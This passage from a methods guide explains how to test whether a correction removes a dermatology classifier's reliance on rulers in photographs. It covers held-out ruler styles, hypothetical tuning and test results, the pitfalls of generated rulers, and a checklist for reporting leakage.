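Suppose an archive contains rulers in twelve styles, and the experimenter randomly assigns six to fitting, two to tuning and four to testing. Choosing the test styles by eye could favour easy ones, and using the six most common styles for fitting would leave only the rarer ones for testing. The experimenter also sets aside some photographs of the six fitting styles, all from patients who appear nowhere else in the experiment, to test the claim about rulers of known styles.

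First comes the choice of the penalty weight λ. The gaps are paired gaps in melanoma probability.

| λ | Gap on the six fitting styles | Gap on the two tuning styles | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 74% |

Judging by the fitting styles alone, the experimenter would probably stop at 1,000, because a stronger penalty gains almost nothing. The tuning styles show that 10,000 is the better choice. With λ fixed at 10,000, the experimenter runs the pasted tests once:

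| Rulers pasted into the test images | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exemplars used for fitting | 0.26 | 0.01 | 96% |
| New exemplars of the same six styles | 0.25 | 0.03 | 88% |
| The four test styles | 0.25 | 0.07 | 72% |

Each row is evidence for a different claim, and a paper that reported only the first would overstate how well the correction works on unfamiliar rulers. The 0.07 is the average of four results: 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.15. With only four styles, the 95% interval based on Student's t distribution runs from just below zero to 0.16, so the average for all ruler styles is rather uncertain. Even if all four gaps had been small, the correction could still fail on many other styles. If half of all ruler styles defeated it, four styles drawn at random would all pass about 6% of the time.

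The style with the gap of 0.15 might be the only black ruler among the twelve. The experimenter may want to add it to the fitting set, which would be sensible if the correction is for a product. But that style can then no longer be used for testing, and the improved correction needs new test styles.

For the natural subset, a second hospital supplies photographs of 80 harmless moles with rulers beside them. The experimenter first compares these rulers with the twelve styles, because if both hospitals buy from the same supplier, the photographs test the correction on new patients and cameras but not on new rulers. Suppose the rulers are different, and accuracy on the 80 moles rises from 55% to 75%, with 18 predictions corrected and 2 spoiled. The margin of error on this 20-point gain is about 10 points either way. On photographs without rulers, accuracy falls by one point for both moles and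 melanomas, so the network has not simply become more likely to call everything harmless.

The experimenter can now report that the correction removed most of the effect of rulers in three of four unseen styles and reduced errors at one other hospital. It would still be too strong to claim that rulers no longer matter, because the correction did not remove most of the black ruler's effect.

### Generated rulers

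An image generator can produce a hundred different-looking rulers in minutes, but they may all share that generator's biases. Rahman and colleagues measured a colour bias in a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step) trained on skin lesions. Between 78.5% and 84.8% of its typical melanoma and benign images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real ones. The average colour of the starting noise largely determined the colour of the finished picture. After the researchers adjusted the noise, the share of images outside that range fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

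The generator also changed features that the researchers had not meant to change. When they increased the pigmentation setting, a separate network that detects such features measured a rise of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation and 7.2 in blue-whitish veil. A generator used to add a ruler could likewise alter the light or the surrounding skin, and the effect of that change would be counted as an effect of the ruler.

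Using the same generator for the correction and the test would therefore be a form of template leakage, even if no two rulers look alike. Rahman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested their method. One network had supplied both the labels that steered the generator and the labels for the control classifiers, so an error in that network could have made the generator and the classifiers agree. They therefore built new control classifiers with labels from a second network, trained separately on experts' labels. The method passed this test for three of the four features, and the fourth had too few suitable images to test.

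It is safest to use generated rulers for fitting, where they may widen the correction, and to keep real rulers for the test. If the test has to use generated rulers, they should come from a different generator than the one used for fitting. The experimenter should also compare their colours with those of real rulers, and have the generator redraw some images without adding a ruler. Any change in the network's output on those images is due to the redrawing itself.

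### When only one style exists

Some archives contain only one kind of ruler. Researchers using them can limit their claim to that ruler, and new photographs of it from new patients can then fully support the claim.

Making more styles is often fairly easy. A researcher can buy ten cheap rulers from different makers, photograph them on healthy skin with the clinic's own camera and cut them out of the photos. Drawn variations take even less effort and work well for finding failures. If the correction stops working when the researcher turns a white ruler black, it doesn't cover rulers in general. But even if it works after every such change, it may still fail on a real ruler with some feature that nobody thought to vary.

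Testers can also remove a real artifact instead of pasting one in. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edited ISIC photographs by hand, covering coloured patches with clean skin from the same picture. It needed only ten edited photographs to correct a network, but the technique suits testing too. Comparing the network's results on the original and edited photographs gives a paired gap for a real artifact, with its natural position and shadow. As with the covered rulers discussed earlier, a few photographs without the artifact need the same editing, as a control. Removing artifacts doesn't provide a second style, but it avoids the doubt about whether a pasted ruler behaves like a real one.

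### A checklist for reporting

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in an information sheet with 21 questions about leakage. For a shortcut correction, a shorter list covers the essentials:

- The claim, worded to name the artifact styles and the hospitals it covers.
- The number of styles, exemplars and patients used for fitting, tuning and testing, and the rule for sorting exemplars into styles.
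- How the experimenter found the exemplars, and whether the corrected network took part in the search.
- How the experimenter looked for duplicates, among whole photographs and among cut-out artifacts.
- Who or what cut out the test patches, and the ranges of position, size, colour and blending.
- The paired gap before and after correction for every style separately.
- Accuracy on artifact-free images, separately for each class.
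- The source of the natural subset, and how many of its images contradict the shortcut.
- The date or fingerprint of the frozen test set, and every later change to it.
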